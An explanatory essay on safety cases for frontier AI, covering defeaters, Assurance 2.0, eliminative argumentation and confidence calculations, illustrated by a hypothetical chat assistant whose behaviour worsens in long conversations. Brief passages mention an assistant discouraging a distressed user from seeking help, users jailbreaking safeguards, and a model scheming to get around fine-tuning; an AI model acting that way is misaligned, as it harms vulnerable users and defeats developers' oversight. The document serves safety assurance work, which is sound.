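# When newly observed uses of an AI system defeat its safety case

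## Safety cases, defeaters and evidence of how AI is used

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated context. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for decades, and since 2024 researchers have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, in which the developer prepares the case before a major decision such as a release, an independent party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides. After a release, though, people find uses for an AI system that its developer did not foresee. Only some of these uses undermine something the argument depends on.

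### Claims, argument and evidence

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and they sketch a case for an AI model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because its capabilities stay below a series of "red lines". The evidence consists of test results, expert consultations and reports from red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults). The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds, including who has access to the model and how the developer assumes people will use it. The sketch is only an illustration, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like this would suffice even for near-term systems.

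The burden of proof lies with the developer. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until they have a convincing argument that it is safe, so the developer has to explain how the evidence supports that conclusion. Test reports or a checklist of good practices are not enough without that explanation.

Many practitioners lay out that explanation as a diagram. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, define a claim as an assertion about a property of the system, evidence as the factual basis for it, and an argument as the reasoning that links the two. A claim made without justification is an assumption. The top claim, which is the conclusion of the whole case, is usually something like "the system is adequately safe". No test can confirm a claim that vague, so the writers split it into narrower claims until they can check each one directly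 against evidence.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) uses the example of a newly installed electric light. The top claim, "the light works", is supported by three smaller claims, that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are each sound. Each smaller claim rests on its own evidence. The argument also includes a statement that these three parts are the only things anyone needs to check. In Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and judging such arguments, this statement is a sideclaim, which means that it justifies a step of the argument. If it is wrong, perfect test results for all three parts do not establish that the light works.

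A premise is anything the top claim depends on, whether an item of evidence, an assumption or a step of reasoning that the writers take as sound. "Assurance case" is the wider term for this kind of argument about any property, such as security.

### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal beginning of the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl and colleagues recount that assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transportation had traditionally meant following specific rules of product design. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that this approach did not push developers to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively. Safety cases emerged as the alternative, and defence, aerospace and the makers of autonomous vehicles later adopted them. Buhl and colleagues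 report little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work; most practitioners consider them effective, while critics warn that an inadequate one gives false assurance.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) was an early and detailed proposal for applying safety cases to advanced AI. Under this proposal, a developer would argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period of deployment is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. To support this, it could argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system reliably behaves as intended, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, but the practice is still young. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*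 described them as "an aspirational north star" that the company is building towards. OpenAI was writing about training runs, not releases, and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, object that proposals for AI safety cases have left out much of what made the method work elsewhere. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until the system is retired. The AI versions concentrate on release and, in their view, treat a model as safe because the developer could find nothing wrong with it. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the argument. The criticism is relevant to unforeseen uses because a safety case that must hold until retirement has to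 account for whatever users do in the meantime.

### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of an argument. Safety engineers took the idea from philosophers, who took it partly from law. In the late 1940s, H. L. A. Hart pointed out that some circumstances defeat the claim that a contract exists even when the standard definition of a contract is met (*Defeasible Reasoning*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

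In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock begins by contrasting deduction with much of ordinary reasoning, which is weaker. Nobody can rationally accept all the premises of a valid deduction and reject its conclusion. But a person who has seen a number of swans, all white, has a reason to believe that all swans are white, and must give up that belief on seeing a black swan in Australia, even though the earlier observations are still true. Such reasoning is defeasible, which means that new information can overturn its conclusion while its premises remain true.

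The black swan is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist called Herbert reports that not all swans are white, and then Simon, whom the listener trusts, warns that Herbert is incompetent. The listener can no longer conclude from Herbert's report that not all swans are white. But Simon has given no reason to doubt that Herbert made the report, or to think that all swans are white, since Herbert could still be right by accident. Similarly, a later discovery may show that a safety case's test results do not support its conclusion, even if every result is correct.

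Assurance work often adds a third kind, the undermining defeater. In argumentation theory, Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* treats undermining as an attack on a premise, alongside attacks on the conclusion and on the inference. Safety engineers use the word more narrowly, for doubts about evidence. Goodenough's *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015) illustrates all three kinds of defeater with a claim that a piece of software is acceptably reliable, based on a clean result from static analysis, which looks for errors in code without running it.

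| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | In the software example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | The code contains errors of a kind that static analysis can detect |
| Undermining | The evidence for the claim | The analysis overlooked some of those errors, because someone misused the tool or left part of the code out |
| Undercutting | The inference from evidence to claim | The code has other errors, such as faults of timing or design, that static analysis cannot detect |

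*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) uses the same classification, but terminology varies across the field. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) has only two kinds of defeater, and it classifies evidence too weak to justify the required confidence as undercutting.

Two more of Goodenough's examples concern testing and are more closely related to how a system is used. Suppose engineers support a reliability claim with tests that they say were randomly selected from the system's operational profile, the mix of conditions it meets in service. Dissatisfaction with how they selected the tests is an undermining defeater. If the tests missed important conditions, the defeater is undercutting, because even accurate reports that the tests succeeded don't establish that the system works.

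Few defeaters are this clear at first. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby use the term "doubt" for a defeater that nobody has investigated yet, and they accept one as loose as "I think there is something wrong here". A team then gathers evidence and removes the defeater from the assessment if the evidence refutes it. If the defeater is sustained, the team must change the argument, the AI system or both, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains.

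### Hazards and defeaters

A hazard is a condition or event through which a system could lead to people being harmed, whereas a defeater threatens an argument. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby write that "a defeater for an argument is like a hazard to a system". *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) points to two ways to find hazards. Fault tree analysis identifies events that can contribute to a hazard, and failure mode analysis evaluates the consequences when something breaks. Someone looking for defeaters instead examines the safety case itself for weak points.

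A single fact can be both a hazard and a defeater. Gohar and colleagues challenge the claim that a small drone can safely fly in the current wind by raising the possibility of unexpected wind shear or turbulence at higher altitudes. The turbulence is a hazard to anyone underneath and a reason to doubt the claim. Goodenough's standard example of a rebutting defeater is the presence of a hazard. Searching for defeaters may also reveal hazards that no one had considered. In the electric light example, a critic attacks the sideclaim by pointing out that the bulb, switch and wiring may all work today but fail soon afterwards, which gives the electrician future failures to consider.

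Defeaters and hazards can also occur separately. In their templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield and colleagues count personal bias in the writing of a safety case as a source of doubt, even though the system itself may be one that would never hurt anyone. Engineers who have listed a hazard and shown that they control it can still rely on their argument while the hazard remains.

### What people do with a deployed system

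Usage evidence is data on what people do with a system after its release. For a chat assistant, the most direct source is the log, which can record when conversations took place, how long they ran and, where privacy rules allow, what the user wrote. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so a developer may also have a second model sort them by topic or look for signs of trouble. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for example, includes an AI assistant that monitors activity and flags suspected policy violations to a member of staff. Surveys can cover things that logs don't, such as why someone turned to the system, though they depend on memory and honesty. Complaints and incident reports come only from people with a reason to write in, so they are a poor guide to how common a use is, but they can reveal a use that nobody had thought to look for. Together these sources let a developer estimate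 the usage profile, which is the share of total use that each kind of use makes up.

The designers of a train or a reactor can describe most of its use before building it. A train carries passengers or freight along known track, and a reactor produces heat in a plant with trained operators, so later evidence of use rarely reveals a very surprising purpose. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) describes how conventional assurance uses this predictability. Engineers argue that a system is safe under particular environmental conditions, called the operational design domain, and they usually focus on harm from intended use and set aside adversarial use.

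A general-purpose AI system has no comparable list of uses. Buhl and colleagues expect that its operational context will often be a widespread release in which many people can use it in open-ended ways. That context also changes. Clymer and colleagues note that users may find new ways to jailbreak a system, or get round its safeguards. They therefore want auditors to monitor continuously whether a safety case still applies, and to revoke certification if evidence emerges that invalidates it. More generally, Gohar and colleagues note that new evidence, shifting contexts and failed assumptions can all reveal new defeaters.

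In a hypothetical example, a developer tested whether its public chat assistant handles distressed users safely before releasing it. The test conversations had at most 20 turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. The safety case relies on those tests, but logs now show that some users have conversations of more than 300 turns.

Does evidence like this undermine a premise of the argument, or does it only add a hazard to the list? If the developer must formally reopen the case, what evidence must it produce, and who has to sign?

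## The view that any credible doubt reopens the argument

Assurance 2.0 gives the strictest answer. It requires a finished safety case to be indefeasible, meaning its justification is so strong that no credible new information would change the decision. If the developer of the chat assistant finds 300-turn conversations in its logs and has reason to worry about them, the case is no longer finished. It stays open until someone has dealt with the worry, even if no user has been harmed.

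### Why the standard is so high

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, begin with the limits of testing. A failure that would stop an airliner from flying on and landing safely has to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type, which means no more than about one failure in a billion hours. Establishing that rate by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies of the system running at once. Engineers therefore need strong reasons to trust the system before they test it, and the safety case has to provide them. Any gap in its argument may hide a safety flaw.

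An indefeasible case may still contain some doubts. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) allow a doubt to remain if the developer knows about it, has examined it and has consciously decided to accept it. A case is not indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody knows about, or if a known doubt has not been addressed. Developers and assessors can also use this criterion to decide when to stop, since a determined critic could otherwise raise objections forever.

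### Deductive steps and the five blocks

Assurance 2.0 asks writers to make each reasoning step deductive. If the sideclaim and all the subclaims are true, the parent claim must be true as well:

(sideclaim *and* subclaim 1 *and* … *and* subclaim n) *implies* parent claim

Many safety cases use inductive steps, in which the subclaims strongly suggest the parent claim but do not guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby object that every inductive step contains an anonymous doubt, because without one it would be deductive. They want the safety case's writers to identify and state what is missing. For a case still under construction, the manifesto *Assurance 2.0* proposes a placeholder sideclaim that reads "something missing here". The placeholder makes the step formally deductive, but no evidence supports it, so it serves as a reminder of the gap. Even a complete argument is not a mathematical proof,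 because its premises, and therefore its conclusion, are only reasonable or plausible.

Writers may use only five kinds of step, called blocks. Concretion makes a vague claim precise. For example, "safe for distressed users" might become "never encourages self-harm". Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one claim for each hazard. Calculation works out a quantity in the parent claim from quantities in the subclaims. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another and cites a theory that connects them. At the bottom of the argument, evidence incorporation links evidence to a claim about what it measured.

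Measurements rarely establish directly what the writers want to know, so Bloomfield and Rushby use two steps to bring in evidence. The first supports a claim about "something measured", and the second, usually a substitution, moves from there to a claim about "something useful". They illustrate the difference with a problem from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engine. Because the data came only from planes that had survived, they showed that a plane could take heavy damage to the fuselage and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that the armour should go where there were no holes. The measurements were accurate, but using them to justify armouring the fuselage would have been a mistake in the second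 step, from damage to survival.

The chat assistant's safety case relies on a similar inference, from passing the 20-turn tests to handling distressed users safely. Logs of longer conversations cast doubt on whether the assistant handles those users safely, even though the test results still hold.

To judge whether evidence is strong enough for the second step, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking, is the logarithm of P(E | C) / P(E | not C), where E is the evidence and C the claim. Suppose an assistant that deteriorates after 100 turns is as likely to pass the 20-turn tests as one that never deteriorates. The two probabilities are then equal and the logarithm is zero, so the tests provide no support for a claim about long conversations. Rough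 judgements of the probabilities are enough, without numbers.

### How a doubt reaches the top claim

Each claim in an Assurance 2.0 case is marked true, false or unsupported. An unsupported claim may in fact be true, but the argument does not currently establish it. A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported, but an assumption counts as true if the writers have labelled and justified it. A parent claim counts as true only when its sideclaim and all its subclaims are true, and otherwise it is unsupported.

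Suppose a reviewer reads the logs and attaches a defeater to the claim that the assistant handles distressed users safely. The defeater is that the assistant's behaviour gets worse in long conversations. Nobody has investigated this doubt, but it immediately makes the claim unsupported and overrides the test results beneath it. The claim above depends on this one, so it becomes unsupported too. This continues up to the top claim, leaving the case open.

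If the developer runs tests of 300 turns and finds no deterioration, the tests refute the defeater and the original case stands. The developer could still keep a record of the doubt for later reviewers who have the same worry. If the tests do show deterioration, they sustain the defeater, and the developer must revise the argument and perhaps the assistant, for example by limiting the length of conversations and arguing that the limited version is safe. Alternatively, the developer can accept the problem as a residual risk and give reasons why it is tolerable, after which the defeater no longer blocks the case.

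The reviewer's defeater is exploratory, meaning that it calls a claim into question without being its exact opposite. Bloomfield and colleagues also define an exact defeater, which states the negation of the claim it points to and takes the place of any other argument for that claim. Some engineers prefer to argue this way throughout. They start from "the system is unsafe" and try to refute every reason why it might be. The two kinds have different effects:

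| Value of the defeater | Claim challenged by an exploratory defeater | Claim challenged by an exact defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported (not yet resolved) | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| True (sustained) | Unsupported | False |
| False (refuted) | Same value as without the defeater | True |

Software can apply these rules. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes analysing Assurance 2.0 cases with a logic-programming engine. But a person still has to judge whether a defeater bears on the claim it points to. In Goal Structuring Notation, another common way of drawing safety cases, experts also decide informally how much of the argument a successful challenge affects.

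### Why an open case does not show that a system is unsafe

When a subclaim turns out to be false, the parent claim becomes unsupported but may still be true. Concluding that it is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, because "if A, then B" does not imply "if not A, then not B". For example, a developer might argue that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon because the model lacks the necessary knowledge. If tests reveal that the model has the knowledge, the developer loses its reason for calling the model safe. The tests don't show that the model is dangerous, though, because safeguards might still prevent it from sharing what it knows.

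The distinction between an unsupported claim and a false one can matter less in practice. Bloomfield and colleagues note that if the top claim is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", then "unsupported" has the same practical meaning as "false". The two also mean much the same to reviewers who place the burden of proof on the developer.

The rules can also make a case look weaker than it is. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that when two alternative arguments support the same claim, the case should require both, because writers could otherwise complete one and neglect the other. A defeater against either argument therefore makes the claim unsupported, even if the other argument would have been enough. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked case with a related problem. The case rests partly on the claim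 that an AI system is incapable of causing harm and partly on the claim that control measures would stop it. Many of the listed defeaters would be fatal if the case rested on incapability alone, but they are less serious here because it relies heavily on control. According to the paper, there are strong reasons to remove the incapability argument. Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, this would also remove the defeaters attached to it.

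### The light that works now

Bloomfield and colleagues apply the rules to the electric light, where the critic's defeater challenges the sideclaim by suggesting that parts which work now may soon fail. One such part would sustain the defeater. The electrician responds to the doubt about the bulb with an exact defeater, "the bulb has a long life", which contradicts the suggestion that it will soon wear out. Evidence that the bulb is an LED makes the exact defeater true and the suggestion false. But nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so the original defeater remains unresolved. The sideclaim is therefore unsupported, and so is the claim that the light works.

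The light has not failed, but the investigation has shown that "works" meant only "works now", while anyone who pays for a light expects it to keep working. In normal practice, Bloomfield and colleagues would revise the case without waiting for a full investigation. They would accept as an assumption that the light could fail in the near future, which sustains the defeater. The revision might add a concretion step that defines a working light as one that works now and can be expected to continue for a specified time, "given a specified pattern of use". The argument would then have one branch for the present and another for the future.

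The safety case assumes that pattern of use, and an unforeseen use can break the assumption. An electrician who expects a hall light to be on for three hours each evening hasn't promised anything about how it will perform if a tenant leaves it on all day. Similarly, the claim that the system "handles distressed users safely" had tacitly applied only to the first 20 turns of a conversation.

### Defeaters that appear after release

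Bloomfield and colleagues wrote these rules with the development and assessment of a case in mind. They call defeaters "a transient phenomenon" and expect the finished case to contain no active ones. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and others, applies the method to systems already in use. Because threats and vulnerabilities may come to light after release, the paper recommends a process for investigating possible defeaters quickly, starting with the most significant. If the developer has to take the system offline, a faster decision leaves people exposed to harm for less time.

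The paper illustrates this with part of a hypothetical safety case about cyberattacks. The developer claims that it can detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days: one to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the system down. The evidence for the last step is a successful test of the emergency protocol, and a defeater challenges it with evidence that staff would not follow the protocol under pressure. The response to new evidence is therefore part of the safety case and can have its own defeaters. Gohar and colleagues' template for recording defeaters also has a field for when a defeater emerges, with "after deployment" as one of the examples.

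A defeater that appears after release, and that the developer cannot refute, may show that the case was never indefeasible. Suppose people were already having 300-turn conversations with an earlier version of the assistant, and the developer never looked at them. Credible information that would have changed the decision was available when the case was approved, so the case was never indefeasible and approving it was a mistake. Repairing the one claim would not be enough, because the search that missed this doubt may have missed others. The error could also extend to other systems. Bloomfield and Rushby encourage developers to build cases from reusable, previously assessed parts, and a flaw in one part would affect every case that contains it.

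Suppose instead that the long conversations began months after release, when a rival service closed and its users moved to the assistant. The answer then depends on what the developer had claimed. If the case covered only conversations of up to 20 turns, it may still be sound, but it no longer covers much of what people do with the assistant. The developer needs a new argument for the new use and has no reason to distrust the old one. A claim that the assistant would be safe throughout a year of public use is harder to defend, because it included a prediction about how people would behave during that year, and the prediction was wrong. A developer can therefore make its case easier to defend by narrowing the claim, but the case will then cover less of the assistant's real use.

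Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that indefeasibility is a human judgement and can be wrong. They also accept that engineers cannot know they have identified every hazard. A case organised by hazards amounts to the claim that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". A new use can reveal an unsafe circumstance even when the original team worked carefully.

In aviation, a system can usually stay in service while its safety case is open. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 report describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration orders workarounds or corrections when a fault is found in service and grounds a fleet only in extreme cases, as it did over the Boeing 787's batteries in 2013. They cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if aircraft keep flying before the repairs and some repairs are imperfect.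 This depends on prompt reporting, dispassionate investigation and a rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the fatal 737 Max crashes to design faults in its MCAS flight-control system, and say that Boeing was not following established safety requirements and that oversight was weak. A developer would need comparable safeguards to rely on this precedent for keeping an AI system running while its case is open.

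It is also doubtful that a frontier AI system could meet the criterion. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that the essence of justified confidence in a system is near-complete understanding of how it works, and their 2024 paper mainly addresses traditional systems such as flight controls. Their 2022 report warns that it may be infeasible to reconstruct reasons for trusting an AI system after it has been built, because such systems lack the structure and design that would provide them. If nobody can explain why the assistant behaves well in short conversations, there will always be a credible doubt about long ones. The developer can still use the rules to find weak points in its argument, but it may never be able to honestly declare the argument complete.

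### Could a vague doubt block any system?

Under these rules, even "I think there is something wrong here" makes the top claim unsupported. A competitor or an over-cautious reviewer could apparently delay any system by attaching a vague doubt and refusing to explain it.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that only credible doubts count against indefeasibility. The developer has to look into a vague doubt, but may then dismiss it as unwarranted. Once satisfied that the doubt is mistaken, the developer can record an explanation and mark the defeater as addressed without writing a full refutation, which can be tedious. If the evaluators disagree, each side can write a supporting argument, which gives them something more definite to dispute than a feeling that something is wrong. The manifesto also warns against excessive conservatism, which pads safety cases with unnecessary evidence and can lead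 to the rejection of good systems.

Residual risks provide another way to close a case. For each doubt that remains, the developer considers how likely it is that accepting the doubt would prove to be a mistake and how bad the consequences could be. Bloomfield and Rushby describe four levels:

- **Significant:** a single doubt poses a risk above the threshold for concern. The developer cannot accept it and must eliminate or mitigate it.
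- **Minor:** a single doubt falls below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. Ten might be acceptable where 100 would not.
- **Manageable:** a group of minor doubts stays below the threshold in both number and combined severity.
- **Negligible:** doubts of the same kind may occur many times and still pose little risk together, such as warnings about programming style.

Doubts may remain at the final assessment only if they are negligible, or minor and manageable as a group. A reviewer's worry that the assistant sometimes sounds abrupt would therefore be unlikely to stop its release, but evidence that it encourages self-harm after 100 turns almost certainly would.

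This reply deals with frivolous objections, but it depends on what counts as credible. Someone who had only ever seen white swans might not have found a black one credible. The search for doubts is also unstructured, as Gohar and Hunter (2025) observe in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, which proposes seven broad categories of defeater as a first step towards standardising it. Until developers have such a standard, confidence that no credible doubt remains will depend on who searched and how thoroughly.

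Barrett and his co-authors therefore want people outside the team, and eventually outside the company, to look for flaws in the case. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the fact that the reviewers were not strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also includes a checklist that covers whether the developer has considered misuse beyond the intended purposes and the variety of people who might attempt it. A checklist can prompt a team to think about unforeseen uses, but it cannot identify them.

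Unforeseen uses also make residual risks hard to rate. To accept a doubt, the developer must estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm, and the paper finds no method in Assurance 2.0 for doing so. With a completely new kind of cyberattack, experts may be unable to describe the hazard, let alone estimate its probability. The developer could promise to monitor the system after release, but it might then doubt whether the monitoring would recognise something so new, and this doubt would also need a risk rating. The paper tentatively suggests relying more on resilience and arguing that it would be sufficient to manage risks nobody could identify beforehand.

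## The view that new evidence lowers confidence by degrees

Assurance 2.0 treats a slight worry and a devastating one alike until someone investigates them, because either leaves the top claim unsupported. Other safety researchers measure confidence in a safety case on a scale, and they raise or lower it with each finding about how people use the system. Some count doubts, and others calculate probabilities.

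### Counting doubts

Eliminative argumentation measures confidence by counting the doubts that engineers have eliminated. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), built it on an idea that goes back to Francis Bacon, that a claim deserves belief only to the extent that someone has eliminated the reasons for doubting it. If engineers have identified n reasons for doubt and eliminated i of them, their confidence is i|n, read as "i out of n". They have no confidence at 0|n and total confidence at n|n. However, i|n is not a fraction, and it has little to do with the probability that the claim is true. A successful test increases confidence only if it eliminates a particular doubt.

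Goodenough and colleagues illustrate the count with the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the keypad's markings are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and a set of logs that show no user errors. Six doubts bear on this evidence:

- The experts may have reviewed an out-of-date design.
- The review process may have been deficient.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
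- There may have been too few trials to expose every ambiguity.
- The users in the trials may have been atypical.
- The conditions of use may have been atypical.

In the example, the engineers have eliminated the first four of the six doubts, so their confidence is 4|6. The remaining two are about how people use the device.

Suppose the manufacturer runs further trials with typical nurses on ordinary wards and reaches 6|6. It then learns that hospitals have begun to clean the keypads with a strong disinfectant, which may blur the markings. This is a new doubt, so confidence moves to 6|7. If tests show that the markings survive the disinfectant, it becomes 7|7. A different discovery could bring back an old doubt. If paramedics have started using the device in moving ambulances, the ward trials no longer show that the device was tested in typical conditions, and confidence drops from 6|6 to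 5|6.

By this count, a claim at 7|7 has survived more challenges than it had at 6|6. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves open whether eliminating a doubt should raise confidence above its earlier level or only return it to that level.

The count depends on how finely engineers divide their doubts. If they list three brands of disinfectant separately, the same discovery produces 6|9. The count also gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one, and in a large case a single doubt barely changes it. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) collected figures from six published cases, which contained an average of 99 defeaters each. In a case of that size, a new doubt about the disinfectant would move confidence from 99|99 to 99|100.

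Goodenough and colleagues call the denominator "not so interesting" and focus on the doubts that remain. Readers of the list will see that the markings may wear off, however many doubts it contains. Goodenough and colleagues also accept that people can always think of more doubts, which they say disturbs most newcomers to the method. At some point the engineers decide they have resolved enough doubts and move on, knowing that new information may make them revise the case.

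### How much one finding counts

Probabilities can give findings different weights. I. J. Good's measure, log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)], is positive when the evidence E supports the claim C and negative when it counts against it.

Let C be the claim that the chat assistant handles distressed users safely in long conversations. Reviewers read a sample of 300-turn conversations and find one in which the assistant discouraged a user from seeking help. Suppose this finding had a 2% chance of turning up if the claim is true, since even an acceptably safe assistant makes occasional mistakes, and a 40% chance if the claim is false. Using logarithms to base 10:

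log (0.02 / 0.4) = log 0.05 ≈ −1.3

The finding is 20 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so it divides the odds on the claim by 20. A developer who was 95% confident (odds of 19 to 1) should now be about 49% confident. One who began at 99.3% should still be about 88% confident. Good's measure gives the strength of the evidence, but the remaining confidence also depends on the developer's initial confidence.

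If the reviewers had found nothing wrong, the two probabilities would have been 98% and 60%. The measure would have been only about +0.2, enough to raise confidence from 95% to 97%. The review could therefore lower confidence far more than it could raise it.

Evidence that looks favourable can even count against a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby retell an example of Good's about the claim that all ravens are black. Suppose one possible world has 100 black ravens and no ravens of any other colour, while a second has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. Each also has a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, where the claim is false, so picking a black raven is evidence against the claim. Similarly, a large number of safe conversations with distressed users may show that far more distressed people use the assistant than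 the developer had assumed, and that some of their other conversations have probably gone badly.

Bloomfield and Rushby also derive a rule for choosing further evidence. New evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the existing evidence alone, but expected if the claim is also true. After 1,000 successful 20-turn tests, another success would not be surprising, so a record of safe 300-turn conversations would add more.

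In practice, reviewers may prefer words to numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) assesses an argument that a model lacks the abilities it would need for scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers applied the reasoning behind measures like Good's but reported their results in five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The test results moderately confirmed the narrow claim that current models do not reliably show the particular behaviours the tests measured. The same results only weakly confirmed that the models lack the basic situational awareness, or knowledge of their own circumstances, that would matter in deployment.

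### From the parts to the whole claim

A developer also needs to know how a weaker part affects the claim above it. Assurance 2.0 includes two ways to calculate this, and both treat confidence as the probability that a claim is true, which is different from any probability stated in the claim itself. Barrett and his co-authors compare it to a weather forecast. If a forecaster who predicts sun is wrong one time in 20, listeners can have 95% confidence in the forecast, whatever probability the forecast itself gives.

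The sum-of-doubts method subtracts each part's confidence from 1 to get its doubt, adds up the doubts, and subtracts the total from 1. The result is the lowest confidence consistent with the inputs, and it holds whether or not the parts are independent. The product method multiplies the confidences together, which is correct only if the parts are independent.

Barrett and his co-authors applied both methods to their cyberattack example, in which the developer claims that it can respond within seven days. This fragment of a safety case has seven parts: three links from evidence to the claims about detecting the attack, updating the safety case and shutting the system down; a sideclaim for each link; and a statement that the three activities follow one another without delay. With illustrative confidences of 60% to 90% in each part, the product method gave about 17%. The doubts added up to 150%,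 so the sum-of-doubts method gave zero.

They then calculated that 95% confidence in the whole claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. They expect that level to be extremely difficult to reach for any of the parts, and the fragment is only a small piece of a much larger case.

Now suppose that the developer reaches 99.3% in every part and releases the system. An incident report later reveals that one group of attackers did all its planning in conversations with the AI system and never posted on the online forums that the developer watches. The developer's confidence that it would detect every new attack within a day falls to 80%. The other six parts contribute 0.7% of doubt each, or 4.2% together. Adding the new 20% gives 24.2%, so the sum-of-doubts method puts confidence in the whole claim at 75.8%. The product method gives 0.993⁶ × 0.8, or 76.7%. Smaller and larger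 changes to one part have these effects:

| Confidence in the seven parts | Sum of doubts | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All at 99.3% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| One at 98%, the rest at 99.3% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| One at 80%, the rest at 99.3% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| One at 0%, the rest at 99.3% | 0% | 0% |

Both methods give lower scores to longer arguments. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, every step has three subclaims and a sideclaim, and the safety case's writers are 99% confident in everything at the bottom of the argument. The product method gives 96% confidence after one level of argument, 85% after two, 52% after three and 7% after four. A more thorough case can therefore score worse than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the result upwards when a longer argument takes smaller and better-justified steps, but Barrett and his co-authors object that such adjustments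 are ad hoc and subjective.

### A panel of language models

The calculations need a probability for each part, and Barrett and his co-authors tried using language models to estimate these. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. Their panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each copy played one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose answers had stayed consistent.

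As a test, the panel answered 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All had already been settled, but they dated from after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. The panel was also more likely to be wrong when its members disagreed, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

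The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters in a published cyber-misuse case was to be sustained. Seven received between 62% and 73%, including the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. The eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its fine-tuning, received 19%. The estimates for each defeater varied by only a few percentage points over ten runs.

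That consistency makes the estimates reproducible, but they could still be inaccurate, because fifty copies of one model share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes. General forecasting questions are also a weak test of whether the panel can judge flaws in a safety argument. Nobody yet knows whether the eight defeaters would be sustained. Barrett and his co-authors suggest adding human experts to the panel.

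### Which doubt to investigate first

Even rough estimates may help a developer to decide where to start. Barrett and his co-authors propose that a team begin with defeaters that challenge the logic of the argument, followed by those that would force the widest changes to the argument or the system. For the rest, it calculates a score:

(probability that the defeater is sustained + impact) / effort

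Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater. Effort is a relative judgement between 0 and 1. The team can also weight each of the three quantities.

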